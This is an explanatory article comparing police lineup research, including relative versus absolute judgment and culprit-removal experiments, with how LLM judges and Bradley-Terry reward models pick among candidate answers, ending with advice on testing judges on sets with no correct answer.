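# Eyewitness Lineup Research and Language Models That Judge Among Candidate Answers

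## What a police lineup and a model judge have in common

In a police lineup, a witness to a crime looks at several people, usually in photographs, and says which of them, if any, they recognize as the culprit. Software developers now give language models a similar task, in which the model reads several answers to one question and picks the best. In both tasks, all the options may be wrong. A witness may see six photographs that don't include the culprit because the police suspect the wrong person, and a model may read six incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem. The right response is to choose none of the six, but one will still look better than the rest.

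Both situations occur outside the laboratory. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. A facial recognition search on an image from surveillance video returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff. The police put an older driver's licence photograph of her into a lineup, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. The charges were dismissed.

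*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for competition mathematics that ran into the same problem. One language model writes a population of proofs, scores them, repairs the more promising ones and picks a winner from the top four through paired comparisons. On problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it started with 32 attempts and ran ten rounds of repairs, but the best proof in the final population earned 0 marks out of 7. The tournament still returned a proof because the procedure always picks a winner.

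### How a lineup works

The suspect is the lineup member the police think may be the culprit. The other members are fillers, people the police know to be innocent and include so that the suspect is not the only choice. A lineup is target-present if it contains the culprit and target-absent if it does not. In police work, the suspect in a target-absent lineup is normally innocent.

Fillers protect against guessing. If nothing makes the suspect stand out, a witness who picks at random from six people lands on the suspect one time in six, and as *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* explains, a larger lineup lowers that chance further. (How to select good fillers is a research question of its own.)

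The witness can choose the suspect, a filler or nobody, and what each response means depends on whether the culprit is in the lineup. The percentages below come from an experiment by Argueta and colleagues. Students studied photographs of a man, took a minute's break, and then looked at six photographs one at a time. For the target-absent lineups, the researchers replaced the culprit with an innocent suspect, the closest lookalike that face recognition software found among 500 police booking photographs.

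| Response | Culprit in the lineup | Culprit not in the lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the suspect | Correct identification (54.9%) | False identification of an innocent suspect (8.2%) |
| Chooses a filler | Known error (14.7%) | Known error (32.2%) |
| Chooses nobody | Missed culprit (30.4%) | Correct rejection (59.6%) |

A longer delay or a different procedure would shift these percentages. The two kinds of wrong choice also have very different consequences. When a witness picks a filler, the police recognise the mistake at once and the filler is in no danger. When a witness picks an innocent suspect, the choice confirms a suspicion the police already hold. As *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* notes, this puts the suspect at risk of arrest, prosecution and prison.

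Police cannot fill in this table for their own cases, since they do not know whether the suspect is guilty. The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, an account of a 2017 lecture by the psychologist Gary Wells, gives pooled figures from 11 field studies of 6,734 real lineups. Witnesses picked the suspect in about 41% of them, a filler in about 24% and nobody in about 35%. So at least 37% of the witnesses who made a choice chose wrongly. Nobody knows how many of the 41% picked an innocent suspect, or how many of the 35% correctly rejected a target-absent lineup rather than failing to recognise a culprit who was in it.

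Experimenters get around this by staging the crime. They know who did it and decide whether that person appears in the lineup, so they can score every response. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, the researchers built each target-absent lineup from six fillers, then replaced one filler at a time with the culprit to make six target-present versions. Every lineup also included a red X that witnesses could select to indicate that the culprit was absent.

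When an experiment has no designated innocent suspect, researchers sometimes estimate the risk that one would be identified by dividing the rate of false identifications by the number of people in the lineup. If 60% of witnesses wrongly pick someone from a lineup of six, the estimated risk is 10%. *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions* criticises this method because it assumes a perfectly fair lineup. A real suspect's photograph often comes from a different source than the fillers' photographs and may look different, so the true risk can be higher.

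### How a model judge works

An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to score, compare or choose among answers, often using written criteria. Judges are faster and cheaper than human graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. It also lists known weaknesses, including sensitivity to the order of the answers and a preference for the judge's own writing.

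A model judge can score one answer alone (pointwise), choose between two (pairwise) or rank several shown together (listwise). In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) report that a knockout tournament among 16 proofs takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120 but is more accurate. The wording of the prompt can also determine whether the judge may reject every answer. One listwise prompt reproduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presents four answers and ends with the instruction "You must make one choice."

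A reward model does a similar job, but it gives each answer a number instead of a written verdict. It is usually trained on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. In one pair from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the question is whether a court must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the legal text supplied with the question only permits the court to do so. A "No" with that explanation is labelled better than a refusal to answer. For versions of a question where the researchers had removed the relevant passages, the refusal is labelled better, however fluent the other answer is.

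In best-of-N selection, a model generates N answers, either kind of scorer rates each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. It does this even when the scorer rates every answer poorly. If six answers get 4, 7, 3, 9, 2 and 5 points out of 100, the program returns the one with 9. *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) describes the same problem in police lineups. Witnesses who use what the paper calls relative judgment pick whoever looks most like the culprit compared with the others in the lineup, and this process has no step at which they could conclude that the culprit is absent.

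Judges choose outputs while a system is running, and they also compare systems in evaluations and supply the reward in training. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe the last two uses as widespread. In training, a wrong answer with a high score affects more than one user, because the model learns to produce more answers like it. For that reason, Chen and colleagues use the lowest of three judges' scores as the reward for a proof.

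Choosing among several answers helps much less when the judge makes mistakes. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and perfect selection among the 32 raised that to 77.2%. Randomly flipping 10% of the judge's verdicts lowered accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. Real judges often do poorly too. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that a GPT-5 judge choosing among four chat responses achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick.

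Even the perfect judge scored only 77.2%, because all 32 answers were wrong for the remaining 117 questions. In one of the test collections that Mahdavi and colleagues use, 15 of the 29 problems have no correct proof among 16 attempts. One of these shares comes from a weak model and the other from hard problems, and a strong model on easy questions would produce far fewer all-wrong sets. Some tests of best-of-N leave such sets out. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) counts only sets that mix right and wrong answers, on the ground that every selector scores the same on the others. That holds only for selectors that have to choose an answer, not for one that could decline them all.

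### Matching the parts

| Police lineup | Model judging |
|---|---|
| Witness | LLM judge or reward model |
| Memory of the culprit | What the model learned in training, plus any criteria or reference answer in the prompt |
| Culprit | Correct answer |
| Lineup members | Candidate answers |
| Target-absent lineup | All-wrong set |
| Identifying an innocent suspect | False acceptance of a wrong answer |
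| Rejecting the lineup | Answering "none of these" |
| Officer who assembles and runs the lineup | Developer who generates the candidates and writes the prompt |

In practice, lineups and model judges differ most in how they handle rejection. In a lineup, "none of these" is a valid result. A reward model outputs only numbers, so it cannot reject anything until a developer sets a minimum score. An LLM judge can reject all the candidates in words, but the surrounding program may ignore it. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tell their checking model that all the candidates may be wrong. If the model approves none of them, the program returns the most common answer anyway.

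Benchmark designers have developed something much like the two types of lineup. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives a model two versions of each science question, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions include an option to abstain.

Searches of both literatures found no published study that applies lineup procedure as a whole to model judges, so the comparison is an argument built from two separate bodies of work. The nearest link is a passing remark by Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. They tested 28 models on exam questions and reported that performance dropped by 30 to 50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. They noted that eyewitnesses also tend to choose when they should abstain.

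### Where the comparison is loose

A lineup has one suspect, and the rest are fillers known to be innocent. Wells and colleagues liken it to an experiment in which the police test a single hypothesis, that the suspect is the culprit. A set of candidate answers usually has no fillers, since any answer may be right and nobody knows beforehand that a particular one is wrong. This makes bad guesses harder to detect. In the target-absent lineups tabulated above, witnesses picked someone 40% of the time, but about four in five of those picks were fillers, which the police would have recognized as errors. When a model judge picks from a set of wrong answers, every pick is a false acceptance, and there is no filler to reveal the error. To catch such errors the way a lineup does, a developer would have to plant answers already known to be wrong.

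A set of answers may also include several correct ones, whereas a standard lineup includes at most one culprit. Two proofs or two computer programs can both be correct, and in the experiment with 512 questions, about seven of the 32 answers to each question were correct on average. This difference disappears if the developer first groups solutions by their final result, as Agrawal and colleagues do, because two different numbers cannot both be the answer. Proofs differ from lineups in another way, because a proof can be partly correct while a suspect is either the culprit or not. On one problem from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the MaxProof population included a proof worth 6 marks out of 7, but the tournament returned one worth 2. Anyone scoring a judge on proofs therefore has to choose the minimum mark that counts as correct, and Mahdavi and colleagues chose 6.

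The last difference favours the model judge, because its memory of earlier answers can be cleared. A witness who has seen the suspect in one lineup may find the face familiar in the next for that reason alone, so psychologists advise police not to repeat the procedure with the same witness and suspect. A developer can restart a judge at any time. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), the judge receives each answer in a fresh context window, with no trace of the other answers or of its earlier verdicts. Unlike a witness, who cannot see the crime again, a judge can also attempt the problem itself. The prompt of Arena-Hard, a widely used chat benchmark, requires the judge to write its own answer before it assesses the two candidates.

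How much this helps depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes. A judge that misreads a problem may misread it again after a restart, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging over several judges cannot remove an error they share. Results from Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this concern is real. When a model checked its own answers on three sets of mathematics and science problems, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points lower than with a plain majority vote. When a stronger, separate model checked the answers using the same prompt, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points higher than with the vote.

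## Why a chooser settles for the closest match

In 1984 Gary Wells traced many mistaken identifications to relative judgment, in which the witness picks whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit. He contrasted it with absolute judgment, in which the witness compares each member with their memory of the culprit and chooses someone only if the match is good enough. When the culprit is in the lineup, a witness using either method will usually pick him, because nobody else should match the memory as well. When he is absent, only a witness using absolute judgment can reject the whole lineup.

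In *The new science of eyewitness memory*, Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) illustrate the theory with the case of Jennifer Thompson, who was raped in North Carolina in 1984. Thompson picked Ronald Cotton from a six-person lineup and again from a later live lineup, where she remarked, "This looks the most like him." Cotton served more than ten years of a life sentence before DNA testing cleared him. Thompson's remark compares Cotton with the other people in the lineup, and a witness could truthfully say the same about someone in any lineup of innocent men.

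### What witnesses did when the culprit disappeared

Wells first looked for the habit of settling for the closest match by using a blank lineup, which consists entirely of people known to be innocent. *Psychology of Lineup Identifications* (Wells, 1984) reported an experiment with 192 students who had watched a staged crime. Students who picked someone from a blank lineup were less credible on the lineup that followed. Those who rejected the blank lineup made far fewer false identifications on the second one, according to a later review by Wells and colleagues. The result suggests that some witnesses will choose from whatever lineup the police show them, but it doesn't establish how many correct identifications in ordinary lineups happen the same way.

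Wells tested this directly in an experiment published in 1993. Some of the 200 witnesses to a staged crime saw a six-person lineup that included the culprit. The others saw the same lineup with his photograph removed and not replaced. The researchers told everyone that the culprit might or might not be there. They didn't add a new face because witnesses might have chosen it for unrelated reasons. Only the five original fillers remained, so any extra choices had to go to people the first group had mostly passed over.

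If the witnesses who chose the culprit had truly recognized him, and would have accepted nobody else, then removing him should have turned all their choices into rejections. In the first group 54% chose the culprit and 21% chose nobody, so about 75% of the second group should have chosen nobody. The review by Wells and colleagues gives the actual figures:

| Choice | Culprit present | Culprit removed | Change (percentage points) |
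|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3% | 6% | +3 |
| Member 2 | 13% | 38% | +25 |
| Member 3 (the culprit) | 54% | – | −54 |
| Member 4 | 3% | 12% | +9 |
| Member 5 | 3% | 7% | +4 |
| Member 6 | 3% | 5% | +2 |
| Nobody | 21% | 32% | +11 |

Only 11 of the 54 points moved to "nobody". The other 43 went to fillers, and more than half of those went to member 2, who had already been the most popular filler. Different people saw the two lineups, so the experiment cannot show how any one witness would have responded to both. But a shortfall of 43 points is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size. Roughly four in five of the witnesses who correctly identified the culprit would apparently have picked an innocent person if the culprit had been absent.

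Witnesses' own accounts are consistent with this explanation. In a 1994 study cited by the review, Dunning and Stern asked witnesses how they had decided. Those who described a process of elimination had made more false identifications than those who said the face "just popped out". Such accounts are weaker evidence than the table, since people often have limited insight into how they recognize a face. Uncertainty may also lead witnesses both to spend longer comparing photographs and to make errors.

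### A low threshold produces the same shift

A purely relative judgment cannot be the whole explanation. As Gronlund and Benjamin point out, a witness who always took the best match would never choose nobody, yet 32% of witnesses in the 1993 experiment did so even when the culprit had been removed from the lineup. Witnesses must therefore apply some minimum standard. Gronlund and Benjamin also complain that nobody ever stated the theory formally, which makes it hard to derive exact predictions from it.

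A minimum standard could also account for the shift to fillers without any relative judgment. Suppose a witness rates the familiarity of the culprit's face at 80 out of 100, member 2's face at 60, and all the others below 40. The witness accepts any face above 50 and, if several pass, picks the most familiar. With the culprit in the lineup, two faces pass and the witness picks the culprit. With the culprit removed, only member 2 passes, so the witness picks that face. A stricter witness with a threshold of 70 would have rejected the second lineup. Neither witness accepts a face because it is more familiar than the others. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, a paper on measuring witness accuracy, describes essentially this procedure as the simplest decision rule for a lineup, in which the witness considers the most familiar face in isolation and chooses it if it exceeds the criterion.

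If the 1993 figures are read this way, 11% of witnesses had a threshold that only the culprit passed, and they rejected the lineup when he was removed. Another 43% had a threshold that both the culprit and at least one filler passed, with the culprit ahead. For 25%, a filler ranked ahead of the culprit, and for 21%, nobody passed. These four groups reproduce the share of witnesses who chose the culprit and the total share who chose fillers in each lineup.

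This reading holds only if witnesses differ in how strict they are, or in how familiar faces in general seem to them. If each face passed or failed independently of the others, the rejection rates of 32% and 21% would imply that the culprit passed only about a third of the time, and 54% of witnesses could not then have chosen him. The requirement is mild, since such differences between witnesses are plausible.

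Clark and Davey (2005) tested the two explanations further by removing the culprit from lineups in two formats. In one, witnesses saw all the faces together. In the other, they saw one face at a time and decided on each before seeing the next, which should make relative judgments harder. If relative judgment causes the shift to fillers, the shift should be smaller in the second format, but it was about equally large in both. Witnesses who see faces one at a time can still compare each with those already shown, so the result doesn't rule out relative judgment, but it fits a low threshold more naturally.

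The shift is a concern under either explanation because it can produce false identifications, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. If comparison causes the errors, the police should discourage it. If witnesses err by accepting weak matches, the police should get them to demand stronger ones, and comparison may be harmless or even useful.

### Is absolute judgment more accurate?

Clark, Erickson and Breneman (2011) tried to settle whether comparison does harm by simulating witnesses on a computer, where the researcher decides which rule the witness follows. Their model, called WITNESS, represents each face as a list of numbers. The simulated witness stores an imperfect copy of the culprit's list and measures how closely each lineup member matches the copy. It then combines two quantities into one measure of evidence:

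evidence = w × (best match) + (1 − w) × (best match − second-best match)

The witness chooses the best-matching face if the evidence exceeds a criterion, and otherwise rejects the lineup. The evidence is the strength of the best match when w = 1, a purely absolute judgment, and its lead over the second-best match when w = 0, a purely relative one. If the best match is 0.10 and the second-best 0.08, the evidence is 0.10 under the absolute rule and 0.02 under the relative rule. The relative rule can still reject a lineup when the lead is too small, so it is less extreme than always choosing the closest face.

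Whether an absolute or a relative rule was more accurate depended on how the simulated police picked fillers. When they picked people who resembled the suspect, as real police usually do, the absolute rule was consistently more accurate. Most experiments, however, use the same fillers whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. With those lineups, neither rule was always better, and relative rules were more accurate when the witness had a good memory and the innocent suspect looked very much like the culprit.

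When the police build a lineup around an innocent suspect, the fillers resemble that suspect and resemble the culprit less. The best match to the witness's memory is then weak, but so is the second-best, and the gap between them can be almost as wide as in a lineup that contains the culprit. A witness who considers only this gap has little to go on. The absolute rule has an advantage because the witness considers how strong the best match is, and so can notice that nobody fits well.

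Fife, Perry and Gronlund (2013), in *Revisiting absolute and relative judgments in the WITNESS model*, accepted these results but disputed what they meant. In a setting where the absolute rule had one of its largest advantages, it identified 37% of culprits and the purely relative rule 22%, with false identifications held at 7%. With an adjusted criterion, a mixed rule with w = 0.25, which relies mainly on the lead, could match the absolute rule almost exactly. The simulations therefore show a disadvantage only for judgments with no absolute component, not a general advantage for absolute judgment.

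The same trade-off makes it hard to tell from real responses alone which rule people use. In another test, Fife and colleagues fitted the model to a single set of responses. A purely relative rule with a criterion of 0.025 and a purely absolute rule with a criterion of about 0.08 both fitted closely.

A later experiment with people conflicts with the simulations. In *Decision Processes in Eyewitness Identification*, a doctoral dissertation that Clark supervised, Moreland (2015) instructed some witnesses to judge absolutely and others to judge relatively. Accuracy was slightly better with the relative instructions, for both ways of choosing fillers. In a second experiment, accuracy improved when the fillers next to the suspect were the ones who looked most like him, an arrangement Moreland designed to encourage comparison. These results are modest evidence, because instructions may not change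 what witnesses do and the first advantage was small, but they make it difficult to argue that comparison itself is the problem. There is better support for the concern that a witness may compare the faces and then accept the closest match without checking whether it fits their memory of the culprit.

### Why a reward score has no zero point

Researchers have to infer a witness's decision rule from the witness's choices, but for a standard reward model, part of the rule is already known from the training formula. The formula comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. In reward modelling, the competitors are answers, and a match is one person's judgment about which of two answers is better.

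Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind this use. Each answer has a fixed true value, which can be written r(A) for answer A and r(B) for answer B. The person comparing them does not perceive these values exactly, and adds a personal bias to each, b(A) and b(B). That person prefers A when

r(A) + b(A) > r(B) + b(B),

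which is the same as saying that b(B) − b(A) is smaller than r(A) − r(B). The last assumption concerns how the difference between the two biases varies from person to person. If it follows the standard logistic distribution, the chance that it falls below any number t is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Putting r(A) − r(B) in place of t gives the Bradley-Terry probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

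The function on the right, the sigmoid, turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

For each labelled pair in training, the network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the better answer, so it learns to score that answer higher than the other. The two scores enter the penalty only through their difference. If a constant k is added to both,

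(r(A) + k) − (r(B) + k) = r(A) − r(B),

and the probability, the penalty and the direction of learning all stay the same.

Suppose, for example, that two reward models score the same three answers. The second model's scores are exactly 6 points lower than the first's.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of answer A | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| Score of answer B | 1.4 | −4.6 |
| Score of answer C | 0.3 | −5.7 |
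| P(A preferred to B) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| P(B preferred to C) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(A preferred to C) | 0.86 | 0.86 |

No set of preferences could show that one of these models is right and the other wrong. The sign of a score is an arbitrary result of training, so it gives a developer no reason to accept answer A under the first model, where its score is positive, or reject it under the second, where its score is negative. All three answers could be correct, or all three could be wrong with A the least bad. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general result that Bradley-Terry scores, when they can represent a set of preferences, are unique up to an additive constant. The preferences therefore determine the differences between the answers' scores but not their overall level.

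The constant can also differ from question to question. Developers usually collect preferences between answers to the same question, so a model could add 5 to every score on one question and subtract 5 from every score on the next without changing its penalty. A score of 2 could then mean different things on the two questions. Sun and colleagues argue for also collecting comparisons between answers to different questions. Enough of these would put the questions on a common scale, although all the scores could still shift up or down together.

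Statisticians remove the ambiguity by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires the scores of all the items to add up to zero. Under this rule, the three answers above score 0.83, 0.13 and −0.97 whichever model the developer starts from. But zero only marks the average of the set. If every answer were wrong, the best of them would still score above zero unless all the scores were equal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists a similar adjustment for reward models, in which the developer subtracts a running average of past rewards, so zero again marks whatever quality is typical.

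A reward model is thus relative in a different sense from Wells's witness. Its scale is relative because the model learned it entirely from comparisons, but it usually reads one answer at a time and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes, gives that answer the same reward whatever the alternatives were. Weak rivals therefore cannot raise a wrong answer's score, whereas a witness may find a face more convincing because the others look so unlike the culprit. The best-of-N program compares the candidates afterwards by picking the one with the highest score.

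The missing zero is harmless when a reward model is used only to pick the best answer. Sun and colleagues point out that such a model only needs to put the answers in the right order, so any transformation of the scores that preserves the order will do. A developer who wants to refuse an answer needs more than a ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability that the response is correct, and that uses such as blocking unsafe outputs need an additional calibration step. The developer could collect answers whose correctness is known, record how often answers with a given score are right, and use the record to convert later scores into probabilities. Training with an explicit "none of these" option is another way to supply a reference point.

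This algebra does not describe an LLM judge that a developer prompts in words. The prompt can state an absolute standard, such as full marks only for a proof without gaps, but the judge may not apply it. Its designers may have used preference data in training, but that does not determine how it will use a scale from 1 to 10, or whether it will reject six bad answers when the prompt allows it to. As with a human witness, researchers can find out only by observing what the judge does.

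### Do reward scores carry absolute information anyway?

The derivation shows that the training objective does not require an absolute scale, but a trained model may still learn an approximate one from purely relative data. One network scores the answers to every question, and it has no separate parameter for each question's constant. Sun and colleagues note that in typical training data each answer appears in only one comparison, so the network has to predict scores from features of the text. If incoherent or evasive answers lose their comparisons on thousands of questions, the network may well learn to give such answers low scores on any question.

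*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) provides a test of this idea, though on an unusual kind of reward model that it proposes. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 9, and the answer's score is the average of the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Training on preference pairs raises the chance that the preferred answer gets the higher rating. Experts selected 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. A version with 32 billion parameters, trained on preferences alone, generally rated the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5.

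That is evidence of absolute information, but it doesn't transfer directly to the standard reward model. Scores on a scale from 1 to 9 cannot all shift freely up or down. The language model's earlier training also included many ratings, so it probably started with some information about what a 2 or an 8 means. The experts also chose responses from the two extremes, whereas a judge facing a set of wrong answers has to notice that a plausible answer is wrong, which is harder.

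When the researchers also gave the model labels of absolute quality during training, marking responses as good, normal or bad, its scores for good responses moved into the range from 7 to 9 and its scores for bad ones into the range from 1 to 3. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and the share of them that are correct, was 26.7% for a general-purpose model without this reward training and 10.6% after training on preferences. Adding the quality labels cut that by about half, to 5.2%.

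Another experiment in the same paper shows that the top-scoring response can still be bad. The researchers wrote a test of 500 role-playing questions with 5 to 10 responses each, and graded every response as good, normal or bad. A standard Bradley-Terry model, trained on role-playing and general data, gave its highest score to a bad response on about 46% of the questions. Choosing at random would have picked a bad response on about 69%, so the model had learned a good deal about which responses were better. The model with quality labels reduced the figure to about 41%. Some of these failures may come from sets where every response was bad, so no ranking could have helped, and others from sets where the model scored a bad response above a better one. A developer who sees only the winning score cannot tell these cases apart.

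On present evidence, a threshold on raw reward scores is a guess until someone tests it on answers of known quality to the kinds of question it will be used for. Suppose a model's scores cluster around 3 on easy questions and around −3 on hard ones. A threshold of 0 would then accept nearly every wrong answer to the easy questions and reject nearly every right answer to the hard ones, even if the model ranked the answers to each question perfectly.

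## Testing a judge on sets with no correct answer

Suppose two judges each choose among six candidate answers to each of 100 questions, with one correct answer in every set. Both pick the correct answer 90 times. The developer then removes the correct answers and reruns the test, allowing the judges to reject a whole set. The first judge rejects 85 of the 100 sets, while the second rejects 5 and picks a wrong answer from the other 95. The judges had the same score on the original test, and adding more sets of that kind would not have revealed the difference.

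An eyewitness study that used only lineups containing the culprit would not reveal the same difference. In the 1993 removal experiment, the witnesses' readiness to settle for someone else showed only when the culprit was missing from the lineup.

Real models differ in the same way. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave models five questions about a passage with one shared list of answer options. They deleted the correct answers to two of the questions and let the models answer "none". On the questions that still had an answer, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate, at 75.0% and 75.3%. On the questions without one, Gemini 3.6 Flash picked a wrong option 28% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 70% of the time.

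A test made only of all-wrong sets has the opposite flaw, because a judge that rejects everything would get full marks. Tam and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they trained Llama 3 8B on exam questions, some of which offered "none of the above". With one training method, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none of the above" was right and hardly changed on ordinary questions, but it fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where "none of the above" was one of the wrong options. At least part of the improvement probably came from a greater tendency to answer "none", which a developer who tested only one kind of question would have missed.

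### Labelling the candidates and counting all-wrong sets

To build a test, a developer collects sets of candidate answers from the system the judge will work in, then labels each candidate right or wrong using a source other than the judge. That source can be an answer key for mathematics questions with a single result, or hidden tests for computer programs. Proofs need graders and a minimum mark for a proof to count as right.

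Automatic labels need to be checked by hand. For *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) sampled 50 programs from Qwen3.6-27B for each of 175 tasks in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The grading software found no correct program for about 66% of the tasks. For 93 of the 175, however, the model had never put its code in the format that the software required, so every attempt failed regardless of its content. A developer who trusted the labels would have mistaken what was partly a formatting problem for a programming problem.

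The labels also show how often every candidate is wrong. For an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Galanti and colleagues generated up to 500 programs per task. The first row below is their own figure, and the others follow from the accuracies they report:

| Benchmark | Tasks with no correct program after 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 57% |
| BigCodeBench | about 20% |
| MBPP+ | about 9% |
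| HumanEval+ | about 6% |

On LiveCodeBench, the hardest benchmark, increasing the number of attempts per task tenfold, to 50, lowered the share of tasks with no correct program by only about six points, to 63%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, produced no correct program for 57% of the tasks after 50 attempts.

Developers often run public tests first and keep only the programs that pass, but this filter lets all-wrong sets through. On LiveCodeBench, at least one of the 50 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed the public tests in 61% of tasks, but only 37% of tasks had a correct program. So in at least 24% of tasks, or about two in five of those that would reach a judge after the filter, every program that passed was wrong. Developers should therefore count all-wrong sets after filtering.

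Sets with no correct answer are also common outside programming. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview) answer 2,450 medical questions five times each and repeated the experiment three times. Their results imply that all five answers were wrong in about 45% of cases.

Multiple-choice questions can hide the problem. In another part of the study, Ji and colleagues generated up to 128 answers per question and prompted the model to consider each option in turn. At most 363 of 16,278 questions, about 2%, had no correct answer among those generated. Unlike an open question, a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, so some attempt will eventually pick the right letter, perhaps through bad reasoning.

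These rates depend on the model, the task and the number of attempts, so they can't replace a developer's own count. The sample doesn't need to be large. If 60 of 300 randomly chosen sets contain no correct answer, the estimated rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

### Removing or replacing the correct answer

The next step is to make matched pairs by putting each question that has a correct candidate into the test twice, once with that candidate and once without it. If a set contains several correct candidates, the second version must leave out all of them.

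Using the same questions with and without a correct option matters because questions differ in difficulty. In *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models that a question might have one correct option, several or none. GPT-4o was right on 89% of the questions with one correct option and 29% of those with none. The missing answers surely explain some of a gap this large, but the design cannot show how much, because the questions with none came from one benchmark and the questions with one came from three others.

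The simplest way to make the second version is to remove the correct answer without replacing it, as in the 1993 lineup experiment. No new candidate can then attract choices of its own, but the set becomes smaller. A judge could take the missing place as a clue, and it has one fewer wrong answer to pick than it would in a real all-wrong set. Eltahir and colleagues kept the number of options constant in their multiple-choice tests so that it could not reveal the removal.

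Replacing the correct answer also keeps the set the same size, but the result then depends on the replacement. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports an experiment on models that assign probabilities to listed choices. The researchers made lists without a correct choice from either random choices elsewhere in the dataset or the question's own wrong choices. With random choices, the models picked "none of the above" for 93 to 100% of the lists. With the question's own wrong choices, they picked it for 79 to 88% of the lists in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and for only 7 to 37% in a dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases. A developer who used irrelevant answers as replacements would overestimate how well such a model rejects plausible ones.

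For a judge, a practical compromise is to generate one extra wrong answer. The first version of a set of six contains the correct answer and five wrong ones, and the second replaces the correct answer with the spare. The spare should be an ordinary wrong answer from the same generator, not one the developer selected for being especially good or bad. Removing the correct answer without replacing it on some of the questions would show whether the judge chooses the spare unusually often.

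Whichever method the developer uses, the remaining candidates must all be wrong. Tam and colleagues give the example of an exam question on the name for an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. Without the correct answer, "a fetus", the option "an embryo" becomes defensible, and a model that picks it has not clearly made a mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, dropped 60 of 400 exam questions when they filtered out cases like this.

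However well they are constructed, matched pairs come only from questions that the generator answered correctly at least once, and those are likely to be easier than the questions it never got right. The test should therefore also include sets in which every candidate was wrong to begin with.

### Reporting choices and rejections separately

The developer now has three groups of sets and should report the judge's responses for each. The percentages here are invented:

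| Response | Correct answer present | Correct answer taken out | All wrong from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the correct answer | 80% | – | – |
| Picks a wrong answer | 12% | 45% | 60% |
| Rejects every answer | 8% | 55% | 40% |

A single accuracy figure would depend on how many sets of each kind the developer happened to include. With separate rates, the developer can work out what to expect in use. If 30% of real sets are all wrong, this judge accepts an answer in about 82 of every 100 sets, and about 26 of those answers are wrong, or 32%. If only 5% of real sets are all wrong, the share of wrong answers among those it accepts falls to 16%. (The rates still mix the judge's ability to tell right from wrong, d', with its readiness to accept, the criterion.)

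The second column has two possible explanations. A judge that picks a wrong answer after the correct one is removed may have failed to notice that it was gone, or may never have recognized it as correct. Kim and Jung separate these explanations by running the original questions several times and keeping only those that the model gets right in every run. A developer can do the same with a judge, and any wrong choices on the questions that are kept are then much less likely to result from failing to recognize the correct answer.

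### What models do when the correct option disappears

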